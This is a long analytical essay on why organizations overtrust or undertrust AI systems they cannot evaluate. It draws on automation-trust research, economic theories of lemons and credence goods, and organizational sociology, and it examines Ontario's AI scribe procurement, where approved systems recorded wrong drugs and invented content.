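# Institutional overtrust: organizations that rely on AI they cannot evaluate

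## What overtrust means for an organization

Institutional overtrust occurs when an organization places more confidence in an AI system than the system's performance on the organization's work warrants. Undertrust is the opposite error, and organizations can easily make either one with AI they did not build. A deploying organization, such as a benefits agency, hospital or insurer, buys a product from a vendor, fits it into its work, and then acts on the product's risk scores, draft letters, file summaries or suggested diagnoses. Often nobody on its staff can measure how frequently the outputs are wrong, so it may rely on a poor system for years, or leave a good one unused, without discovering the mistake.

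The concepts for describing overtrust are older than current AI. They come from studies of autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, and the standard reference is Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation* (2004).

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system will do its task well. Lee and See define it slightly more narrowly, as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behavior, so a caseworker who enters the recommended score relies on the system, whatever they think of it. An observer can see reliance directly but has to ask about trust or infer it.

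Lee and See describe several steps between trusting a system and using it. Beliefs about the system shape a person's attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances permit. Workload, time, the effort of setting the system up and the person's confidence in their own skill all affect the outcome. An operator may trust a system but not have time to engage it. Another may doubt the system but use it because they trust their own judgment even less. A recent survey, *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), suggests that the link between trust and behavior can be very weak. It asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they trusted the answers and whether they double-checked them, and found a correlation of 0.01. Most were students, and the survey used only one question for each measure, so the result is limited evidence about hospital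 staff. It is still a reason not to use a trust questionnaire to predict who will check.

In Lee and See's scheme, overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, leads to disuse. For example, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the match between trust and a system's ability "calibration," a word also used for the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

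Even when trust matches a tool's ability on average, it should also follow differences in ability between functions and over time, which Lee and See call resolution and specificity. An agency with a single opinion of "the AI" will misjudge it if the tool handles housing claims well and disability claims badly. The agency will also misjudge the tool if it formed that opinion in January and the vendor replaced the model in March.

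The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting or checking those that are wrong. Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines over-reliance as following advice that is worse than the answer people would have reached alone, and under-reliance as passing up advice that is better. By this definition, an office can be right to rely on a mediocre system if its unaided work is worse.

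Undertrust also harms people. In a field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found that injury-related hospitalizations of children fell by 21% when workers had an algorithm's support. An agency that was too cautious to use such a tool would forgo that reduction. Undertrust can also be more common than overtrust. In an experiment with teams of people and AI answering questions, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, while they abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice 1.7% of the time.

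Automation bias, a person's tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, is one of several causes of over-reliance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this explicit duty falls on the provider, while the deploying organization controls many of the causes, such as workload and training. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention the bias.

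### Where an organization's confidence sits

Faria, in *Group Belief*, describes a dispute over whether an organization can believe anything. Summativists hold that a group has a belief only if at least one member has it, while their opponents allow for group beliefs that no member shares. We can study organizations without settling this, because outsiders can see how an organization commits itself. It signs contracts, writes procedures, and decides how many people will review outputs and how long they get. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) similarly defines trust as a willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and bounded the risk. If the assessment badly understates the risk, the controls that follow cannot correct the error.

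An organization first commits to an AI system by buying it, and it may do so well before there is good evidence that the system works. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) discusses its authors' tools for predicting survival and side effects in head and neck cancer. Several organizations were eager to use one of them months before the team had finished validating it. At that stage, a buyer knows what a system is for but has no record of how well it works. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators initially had high trust in automation because they had read a description of its purpose.

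The people who buy a system are often not the ones who use it. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) cites a study of criminal courts and web newsrooms in which managers praised the new systems while employees avoided them as much as they could.

Written procedures can also make it harder for staff to act on their doubts about a model. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline see a risk score for each call, and according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) the guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest-scoring cases. A worker who doubts a top score has to go against the guidelines to act on that doubt. A lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al.* (2023), alleges a much harsher practice, in which the company set targets to keep patients' stays in nursing facilities within 1% of the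 length a model predicted and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the model for coverage decisions and that the suit has no merit. A patient advocate told the health news outlet STAT that such algorithms are only suggestions on paper but become "a hard-and-fast rule" in practice (Ross and Herman, 2023).

The suit also alleges that UnitedHealth knew the model's error rate was high. If so, the company relied too much on the model without overtrusting it, and its motive was more likely money. An outsider who saw only the 1% target could not tell whether the company overtrusted the model or used it despite knowing about the errors.

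Staffing decisions can also commit an organization to trusting AI, though less visibly. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had to watch a highly reliable system while doing other tasks missed failures, while people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots did no better at the combined job than novices. Handing the monitored task back to people for ten minutes markedly improved their detection of later failures. An office that adds the review of AI outputs to a full caseload has in effect decided to trust those outputs, whatever its written policy.

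Finally, frontline workers as a group can come to rely more on an algorithm without any of them changing their mind. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced child-welfare screeners made decisions closer to the algorithm's scores than senior screeners who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. If that pattern holds as people leave, turnover alone will raise an agency's reliance on the tool.

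An organization can therefore overtrust a system that every individual user doubts. In a clinic, for example, every nurse may think the triage tool is poor but still let its outputs through, because an override takes a written justification and a supervisor counts the overrides. Each level may also rely on another to do the checking. The nurses may assume that the purchasing department tested the tool, while the purchasing department assumes that the nurses will catch its mistakes. Lee and See use the term "meta trust" for one person's trust that other people's trust in the automation is appropriate. In 2004 they noted that research had not yet looked at how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for a system.

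Two American missile-defense systems show how much the rules for using automation matter. Kahn and colleagues write that the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS have comparable automatic functions, but that the Army made automatic engagement the default and trained by rote drill, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar track. In 2003, Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents in which three people died. The Navy's approach had failed in the opposite way in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, under extreme stress, mistook an airliner for a descending military aircraft, although AEGIS had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian one. The crew shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

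### Two offices

The error is hard to see from the figures managers usually have. Suppose two benefits offices use the same system, and 850 of every 1,000 outputs are right and 150 are wrong. Staff in both offices accept 90% of the right outputs, but staff in Office A accept 80% of the wrong ones, while staff in Office B accept only 30%.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 850) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 150) | Overall acceptance rate |
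|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 765 | 120 | 88.5% |
| Office B | 765 | 45 | 81% |

Office A lets through nearly three times as many errors as Office B, but a manager who saw only the last column would not know it. The system is right 85% of the time, and A's acceptance rate is slightly closer to that figure than B's, so A might even seem to have the better judgment. But A's review does little better than chance. If its staff had accepted 88.5% of the outputs at random, about 133 errors would have passed instead of 120. A third office could accept all 850 right outputs and 35 wrong ones, which would give it the same acceptance rate as A with less than a third of the errors. A and B also each reject 85 right outputs, so an office can rely on the system too much and too little at the same time.

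*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same objection to research practice. Of the 22 experiments it reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not show whether they were right to agree. Even the split in the table does not show why a worker accepted a correct output. They may have judged it well or already reached the same answer. To separate the two, most of the experiments had people record their own answer before seeing the AI's. An office would have to add this step to its work.

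### Evaluation capacity

To fill in the table, an organization must know which outputs were wrong. Evaluation capacity is what it needs for that:

- people who can design a test, which includes choosing representative cases and deciding beforehand what counts as an error;
- cases from its own work with known answers;
- access to the system, so that it can run those cases on the version its staff use;
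- time, both for the testers and for the experts who establish the answers.

Estimating Office B's 30% to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 80 wrong outputs. If the system is wrong 15% of the time, collecting that many takes about 540 cases with known answers, or 180 hours of work if an expert needs twenty minutes to establish each answer. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, it takes about 4,000 cases, so the better the system, the more work it takes to learn whether staff catch its mistakes.

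An organization with plenty of staff and past cases may still be unable to test an AI system properly. It may not know the right answers for those cases. An agency that decides not to investigate a family, for example, may never learn whether the child was in danger. The right answer can also be disputed. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose vendor measures fairness by a fixed ratio of selection rates, which may not match what discrimination law requires. The people who know the work may know nothing about test design, and any data scientists may work in another department and have no part in the purchase. The organization's access to the system depends on what the contract allows. Adensamer and colleagues warn of a "responsibility vacuum" when an organization introduces such systems, and testing is the kind of task that no one may take on.

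### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers the whole problem. Economic theory can explain why a buyer that cannot test a product would misjudge it, but not how often this happens. Purchasing records show what a public body asked for and accepted before it signed, but not what happened afterwards. Audits and independent tests measure how a system in use performs, sometimes comparing it with the vendor's claims, but a bad result does not reveal what the organization believed. Official inquiries can establish who knew what and when in more detail than any other source, but because they follow failures, they cannot show how often failures occur. Researchers running experiments can set the right answers in advance and change one thing at a time, as in trials where caseworkers failed to judge how good a chatbot was. But in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis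 reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and experiments on individuals leave out the contract, the procedure and the supervisor.

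## Why a buyer that cannot test misjudges an AI system

Economists and sociologists were studying buyers who cannot judge what they buy long before organizations began buying AI. Their theories give good reasons to expect such buyers to misjudge a product and to keep misjudging it. The theories explain less well why these buyers would trust the product too much rather than too little, and some predict too little trust.

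### When only the seller knows the quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) models a used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average. Because buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, both sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, so buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

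In Akerlof's numerical example, the cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A car of quality 1 is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and the same ratio holds for every car, so all of them should sell. But at a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or below. Their average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. At a price of 0.75, the average quality drops to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the cars on offer are worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no car sells.

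Unlike a car owner, an AI vendor has no use for an unsold copy of its product, and an extra copy costs it little. A low price therefore would not make it withdraw a good product, but would give it less reason to build one. If a hospital cannot distinguish a carefully tested triage tool from a careless one, the vendor that paid for the testing cannot charge more for its tool. Akerlof argues more generally that the reward for quality then goes mostly to sellers as a group, because good products raise the average quality that buyers expect. The theory therefore predicts poor products and low prices, and in the extreme case no sales.

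Akerlof's model predicts that buyers will refuse to buy. They know the average quality and never pay more than it is worth to them, so they overrate bad products and underrate good ones but are not too trusting overall. The model would produce overtrust only if buyers also overestimated the average, perhaps because everything they had read about such products came from vendors.

A vendor that has never seen an agency's cases may also have little idea how well its product will perform on them. Akerlof notes that trade resumes if both sides share the same estimate of each car, since owners of good cars no longer have private knowledge that gives them a reason not to sell. An agency and a vendor can likewise agree on a sale in good faith when neither knows whether the product suits the work.

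Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as ways to reassure buyers, but all of them require someone to notice poor quality eventually, as the buyer of a used car does by driving it. A guarantee pays out when the buyer can show that the product failed. A brand protects customers because they can stop buying it, which they will do only once they know it is bad. Licensing leaves the judgment to a licensing body, which must be able to test the product.

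### Why use does not correct the mistake

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which people inspect before they pay, and wine as an experience good, which they judge by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for goods that buyers cannot judge even afterwards. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Emons, in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones were faulty, so the customer cannot tell from working brakes whether the repair was needed. A bad outcome proves little either, since a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last checkup may later start to hurt.

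Whether an AI product is a credence good depends on how the organization uses it. A manager who attended a meeting and reads the automatic summary that afternoon can see many of its mistakes, so the summary is closer to an experience good. A fraud score that leads an office to refuse a claim is a credence good if nobody rechecks the claim. The same score becomes a search good if the office first runs the system on old claims whose right answers it knows.

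Without such a test, the office's records can mislead it. Suppose it follows a system's advice to refuse 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the wrongly refused people appeals and 80% of those appeals succeed, the office records 16 reversals. A manager would see an error rate of 1.6% when the real one is 20%. The 180 people who did not appeal may not know they were entitled to the money, or may not have the energy to fight for it. People whom the office wrongly approved have even less reason to complain. After ten years of such records, the manager would be more confident in the system but still would not know its real error rate.

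Lack of feedback can also preserve undertrust. An agency that turns a system down has no outputs to compare with its own decisions, so it never sees which mistakes the system would have prevented. An agency can also draw too much from one bad outcome. If a model gives a family a 2% risk of serious harm and the child is then harmed, the score may still have been right, because two in every hundred such children will be harmed. The agency may stop using the model after that one case, even though it would need outcomes from a large group of families with similar scores to tell whether the model was wrong.

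Buyers in the credence-goods literature are not necessarily naive. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes customers who worry, after paying the bill, that the expert did unnecessary work or charged for work never done. A mechanic's customer may have these doubts and pay anyway because they need the car.

The US government once bought a credence good of this kind, background checks on employees, on a large scale. *Contracting Fairness* (Kettl, 2016), a congressional testimony, describes how the Office of Personnel Management hired a company, US Investigative Services, to run the checks and paid it partly according to how many clearances it approved. Investigators later found that the company had long been certifying unfinished checks as complete and that some of its employees had falsified records. The government could not easily tell a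 thorough check that found nothing from an unfinished one without repeating the work.

### How large a test has to be

An organization can make up for missing feedback by checking a random sample of outputs, including ones that drew no complaint, but it has to decide how many to check.

Suppose an agency tries a system on two cases, about the size of a test that Ontario ran with two recordings, and both outputs are right. The usual way to express what the agency has learned is a 95% upper bound, the highest error rate at which a clean result would still turn up one time in twenty. If a system errs at rate *p*, the chance of *n* right outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

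*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With two clean cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 78%. The agency has ruled out almost nothing, since a system that is wrong more than three quarters of the time would still pass one such test in twenty. Sixty clean cases lower the bound to about 5%, and 300 lower it to about 1%. Except in very small tests, dividing three by the number of clean cases gives nearly the same bound.

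A buyer may only want to know which of two kinds of vendor it is dealing with. Suppose half of vendors sell systems that err on 5% of cases, and the other half sell systems that err on 20%. The buyer picks a vendor at random and accepts its system only if the system makes no mistakes in a test.

| Test cases, all right | Good vendors that pass | Bad vendors that pass | Chance that a vendor that passes is good |
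|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 64% | 59% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 85% |
| 30 | 21% | 0.1% | over 99% |

If a system handles two test cases without error, the chance that the agency has a good vendor rises from 50% to only 59%. If 200 agencies each ran this test, half on good vendors and half on bad ones, 154 would buy. Of those, 64 would have a bad system, and 10 other agencies would have rejected a good one.

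A failure is more informative than a pass in such a small test. One mistake in two cases lowers the chance that the vendor is good from 50% to 23%.

Thirty cases without an error are nearly conclusive, but requiring them would exclude four fifths of the good vendors, since even a good system usually makes a mistake or two in thirty tries. The agency would do better to accept any vendor with three errors or fewer in thirty cases, a rule that 94% of good vendors and 12% of bad ones would pass. With 100 cases and a limit of ten errors, 99% of good vendors and fewer than 1% of bad ones would pass.

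Rarer errors take larger tests to find. For a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once in 100 outputs, a tester needs about 300 cases, and for one that occurs once in 1,000, about 3,000. At twenty minutes of expert time per case, the second test takes 1,000 hours. A clinic group with 30,000 appointments a year would meet that rarer mistake about 30 times a year, which is a lot if the mistake is a wrong drug dose in a patient's notes. Errors that affect small groups of people are also hard to find. If a tenth of an agency's claims concern disability, a random test of 300 claims will contain about 30 of them. Even if the system makes no mistakes on those 30, the tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate on disability claims is below about 10%.

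All these figures hold only if the agency drew the cases at random from its own work, knew the right answers and tested the version its staff would use. If the vendor picked the cases, testing more of them does not help much.

The number of cases a test needs depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the size of the buyer. A clinic with five doctors needs 300 cases, as many as a national health service, but has far less to gain from the result. Small buyers therefore have good reason to let someone else do the testing.

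### Why large organizations may not test either

One expert would need two and a half weeks to test 300 cases at twenty minutes each. A large agency can afford that, so cost alone is a weak explanation for why it doesn't test.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and use it. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Part of their case comes from studies of individuals. For example, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned a second one, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

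A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can end up in what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout." It no longer understands the signs that should change its expectations, so it sees no reason to invest. The longer it waits, the more it costs to catch up, because later knowledge builds on what it failed to learn. The firm also has trouble recognizing what it lacks, since it "needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately."

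An agency that cannot test an AI system might read that a product is 95% accurate and not think to ask which cases it was tested on. It would also have trouble seeing why it should hire someone who would ask. Consultants can help, but Cohen and Levinthal argue that much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the organization and that new technical staff take considerable time to fit in. For example, an outside statistician can calculate the sample size for a test but may not know which refusals break the agency's rules. Appointing one in-house AI expert is not enough either, because the managers who receive the expert's warnings must know enough to understand them.

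Cohen and Levinthal mostly expect locked-out firms to neglect good technology. They argue that lockout can cause "not-invented-here" syndrome, in which a firm resists outside ideas. But lockout keeps beliefs from changing, so an agency that starts out enthusiastic about a product will also tend to stay that way. Applying their theory to software purchases is an analogy, because they tested it on companies' research spending.

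Kettl's *Sharing Power* (1993) examines the same weakness in the US government. It draws on cases that include a federal telephone system, toxic-waste cleanup and nuclear weapons production, and concludes that the government has often been a poor judge of the markets it buys from. Kettl's remedy is for the government to become a "smart buyer," which in later testimony means specifying clearly what to buy, choosing good suppliers and checking the quality of what arrives. This takes skilled staff, and Kettl noted that the White House budget office listed purchasing among the government's most critical skill gaps.

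AI makes each of these steps harder. To specify what it wants, an agency has to say how many errors it will accept, and what kinds. To choose a supplier, it has to compare vendors on the same cases. Checking quality on delivery is not enough if the vendor later updates the model. Kettl thought off-the-shelf products were easier to buy because the products and their prices are more transparent. The price of off-the-shelf AI may be transparent, but its performance depends on the buyer's own cases.

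Kettl found contract-management problems in half of the areas on the US Government Accountability Office's list of federal programs most prone to waste and fraud. The list contains only troubled programs, so it cannot show how often purchasing goes wrong. Buyers do seem able to improve, since Kettl judged stronger contract management essential in half of the 24 removals from the list. Private companies have the problem too. Nearly 30 carmakers had to recall vehicles with airbags from one supplier, Takata.

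A smart buyer does not need to know how to build the product. Kelman argues in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that the skills of specifying requirements, selecting suppliers and administering contracts differ from those of making computers or running schools. By the same logic, an agency can test a model even if none of its staff could train one.

### Buying for legitimacy

Kettl's remedy assumes that the organization wants to know how well its purchase works. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, give reasons to doubt that it always does. They argue that modern societies come to regard certain professions, programs and technologies as the proper way to run an organization. Even if these do not work, adopting them makes an organization look rational and up to date and, in their words, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence."

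In one of their examples, a company may commission economic forecasts that nobody in it reads, understands or believes, because the forecasts reassure investors. If the company's plan fails, its managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. An AI risk score could serve an agency in the same way.

Practices that an organization adopts for appearances often fit its work badly, and close inspection would document the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect such organizations to separate their official procedures from their daily work, assume that everyone acts in good faith, and keep evaluation to a minimum. As illustrations, they write that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and that public services avoid data about their effectiveness, but they do not measure how common this behavior is. They also acknowledge that assuming good faith may sometimes be the most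 reasonable way to get people to do their best.

Meyer and Rowan's theory differs from Cohen and Levinthal's in what should happen when an agency hires capable evaluators. If the agency lacked only knowledge, its testing should improve. If it bought the system for legitimacy, it may give the evaluators nothing important to test, or file their report and change nothing. An agency that buys for legitimacy need not overtrust the system, because its managers may have no opinion about whether it works. Staff may also ignore the system once the agency has announced it, in which case the agency would rely on it very little.

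Organizations also copy one another. DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 article on the "iron cage" asked why organizations in the same field become so similar, and Powell (2023) summarized the answer in *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Fierce competition makes organizations alike by eliminating those that perform badly. Where competition is weaker, organizations in a well-structured field may still converge because they face the same regulators, their professions promote the same practices, or they imitate each other when success is ambiguous or unpredictable. Many public bodies fit this second case. A benefits agency does not lose claimants to a rival with better software, and it often cannot say what good software would have achieved.

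Copying other buyers can be a sensible way to reduce testing. If ten hospitals have each tested a system on 30 of their own cases without finding an error, and their patients are similar, an eleventh can rely on 300 clean cases, which put an upper bound of 1% on the error rate. But if only the first hospital tested the system and the other nine copied its decision, all ten purchases rest on the same 30 cases, and the bound is about 10%. If the first hospital bought the system because of a demonstration, there may be no test cases at all. The eleventh hospital can't tell these situations apart if all it sees is ten satisfied customers.

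Under this theory, imitation can spread a ban through a field as easily as a purchase. In the same lecture, Powell criticized the original article for not explaining how practices fall out of use, and asked what happens when professions within an organization clash. For example, a hospital's data office might favor a product because other data offices do, while its nurses oppose it because other nurses do.

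### What tips an organization one way

Ignorance makes a buyer's judgment unreliable but doesn't push it in a particular direction. The buyer's circumstances have to do that, and a deadline is a simple example. Suppose that after two clean test cases, an agency puts the chance that a system is good at 59%. A good system would save it $100,000, and a bad one would cost it $150,000 to fix. Buying would lose the agency about $2,500 on average, so it should decline or test further. Now suppose it also has a $50,000 grant that expires unless it signs by the end of the year. Buying now gains it about $47,500 on average, although it knows no more about the system than before. Its officials may still have the same doubts when they sign. In the previous section's terms, the deadline has led the agency to rely on the system but not yet to overtrust it.

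Savings already in the budget can turn reliance on an AI system into overtrust. If an agency's finance department has cut the posts the system was supposed to replace, an evaluation that finds serious errors will also create a budget shortfall, so managers have a reason not to order one. The cuts may also have removed the people best able to notice mistakes. Over time the agency will therefore record few of the system's errors, and new managers who never heard the original doubts will have only those records to go by.

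Fear of blame can lead officials either to buy an AI system or to drop one. While most similar agencies are buying, an official who refuses may have to explain why the agency is behind, and one who buys can point to the others if the system fails. After a public scandal, an official who keeps a similar system has to explain why, even if the system is sound. If blame matters as much as Meyer and Rowan's argument suggests, agencies would adopt and drop such systems in waves, with little connection to how well each one performs.

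Agencies that overrate a system are more likely to buy it than agencies that underrate it. Because of this selection effect, overconfident buyers would be overrepresented among organizations that use AI even if prospective buyers erred equally often in both directions. Researchers who study only organizations that use AI will therefore find more overtrust than exists among all prospective buyers, and they will miss the agencies that wrongly turned down a good system.

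## Evidence from purchasing: how public bodies judge AI before they buy

Public bodies usually have to write down what they want from a product, how they will score the bids, and how each bidder scored. Auditors and researchers can use these records to see what buyers ask about an AI system and how they use the answers.

The most detailed record comes from Ontario, Canada. In 2025 the province opened a list of 20 approved vendors from which clinicians could buy AI scribes, which record appointments and draft the medical notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how those vendors got onto the list.

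### How Ontario scored AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the competition. It consulted the health ministry, the agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as security controls and the ability to produce comprehensive notes. Vendors that did went on to a second stage, in which evaluators scored each bid out of 530. A bid needed 371 points, or 70%, to get onto the list.

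| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Security, including outside audits and risk assessments | 93 | 55 |
| Willingness to accept the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Note formats, languages and multiple speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
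| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy made up 4% of the score, while presence in Ontario, including local partnerships, ownership and the location of the head office, made up 30%. No criterion in this stage had its own minimum score, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy, bias and all of security, losing 123 of the 530 points, and still reach 407, well above the 371 needed to pass. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would lose 159 points and need full marks on everything else to pass.

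The average approved vendor scored 405 points, 12 of them for accuracy. A vendor with that score would have passed with the other 393, so the accuracy test made no difference to its outcome. A province may have good reasons to favor local companies, but where a company is based does not help a doctor judge whether a note is right.

The auditor recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias. Supply Ontario replied that the weight was appropriate when the mandatory criteria were combined with the scored ones. The mandatory stage did cover security and comprehensive notes, but vendors passed it by declaring that they complied, so the dispute is about whether a vendor's declaration counts as evidence. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases "to ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized," but did not mention accuracy.

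### What the accuracy test found

The 20 points for accuracy depended on two simulated conversations between a clinician and a patient. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings, and each vendor ran them through its own system and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

All 20 of the vendors that Supply Ontario went on to approve had made mistakes:

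- Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

Some of the invented content could affect later treatment. One note included "no masses found," although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Another doctor might read this as the result of an examination.

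The systems may have been worse than these results suggest. Vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but no evaluator watched them produce any. A vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best version. If a system invents something in half of its notes, it has a 97% chance of producing at least one note without an invention in five attempts. The auditor raised this as a risk but did not accuse any vendor of doing it.

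Supply Ontario agreed to "consider" live demonstrations in future. These demonstrations are evidently practical, because a national program that funded AI scribes for up to 10,000 Canadian clinicians included them in its vendor selection. *Scaling Up* (2026), the C.D. Howe Institute's summary of a meeting on health AI, describes how that program built on Ontario's earlier work.

A clinic cannot use Ontario's test to estimate how often a scribe makes mistakes, because the 20 vendors' 40 notes covered only two conversations. If one conversation included a drug with an easily misheard name, many systems may have failed for the same reason. The published results also leave out the bidders that Supply Ontario rejected, so readers cannot check whether the approved systems were better.

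Unlike Akerlof's car buyers, Supply Ontario did have information about the defects. The test gave it written comments describing wrong drugs and invented treatment plans, but the vendors still got onto the list. Most of that information did not reach doctors. Supply Ontario told clinicians in *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025) that the approved products "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy." OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, described the list as "a curated selection built around real-world clinical needs" in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025).

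A doctor who read only these announcements could not have known that 12 of the 20 systems had recorded a wrong drug. Doctors who chose a scribe from the list were trusting that Supply Ontario had good reasons to trust the products on it, which Lee and See call meta trust. Doctors could still buy other products or none, but few clinics could have run a better test themselves.

### The doctor as the final check

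Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for government purchasing, rejected the criticism. According to the radio station CJME, Crawford said practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, and that the errors had come up only in testing. He also said doctors who use the scribes save an average of five to seven hours a week.

Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, said it was not news that "2024-era scribes hallucinated" and added that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review" (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe in Alberta, said that older models were much less accurate than current ones and that physicians remain responsible for checking each note (Glauser, *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*,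 2026).

Li and Falk are probably right that newer scribes make fewer mistakes, although Falk added that they "probably still do" hallucinate. The auditor doesn't date the tests. Falk and Li place them in 2024, while participants in the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting applied the findings to tools in use through the summer of 2025. On either date, the objection that the tests are outdated also weakens the case for the approvals, because outdated tests can't show that today's scribes are accurate. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* sets the arrangement to run from April 2025 to April 2028, and vendors will probably change their models several times in that period.

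The argument about review depends on whether doctors check the notes. OntarioMD's guidelines told them to, but Supply Ontario did not require scribes to have a sign-off feature for doctors to confirm that they had. Crawford's "always" therefore describes what doctors are supposed to do, and the province had no sign-off records to test it against. The auditor recommended a compulsory sign-off, and Supply Ontario agreed to work with vendors on whether future purchases could include one. A sign-off would show only that a doctor had clicked a button, which is weaker evidence of review than a count of the errors doctors had corrected.

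Review does catch some errors. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that a scribe had recorded a patient from Iran as being from Iraq, and a patient who had two drinks a week as not drinking at all. Haque corrected both errors. Missing details were the most common problem in Ontario's test, and they are probably harder to catch because nothing in the note reminds the doctor of them.

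Careful review also reduces the time savings that make scribes attractive. A doctor who sees 100 patients a week and saves six hours saves 3.6 minutes per patient. Spending two more minutes checking each note would cancel more than half of that.

The auditor did not examine notes from real appointments, so the audit cannot show how many errors doctors missed or whether any patient was harmed. It also does not show that Ontario would have been better off without a list. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool used by a former employee of an Ontario hospital recorded patient information at a meeting and sent the notes to current and former staff. Falk worries that clinicians without an official program would turn to consumer tools. That is a good reason to have a list, but it does not justify making accuracy 4% of the score.

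### Taking the vendor's word

Ontario relied heavily on self-attestation, in which a buyer accepts, without independent proof, a vendor's declaration that its product meets a requirement. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no outside security audit or certificate, and five submitted no assessment of security threats or privacy risks. The rules let bidders give a date by which they could supply these documents, and all the vendors declared that they maintained them. Supply Ontario also accepted vendors' word that they kept patient data in Canada. It asked them to describe their procedures for addressing bias but not to show test results.

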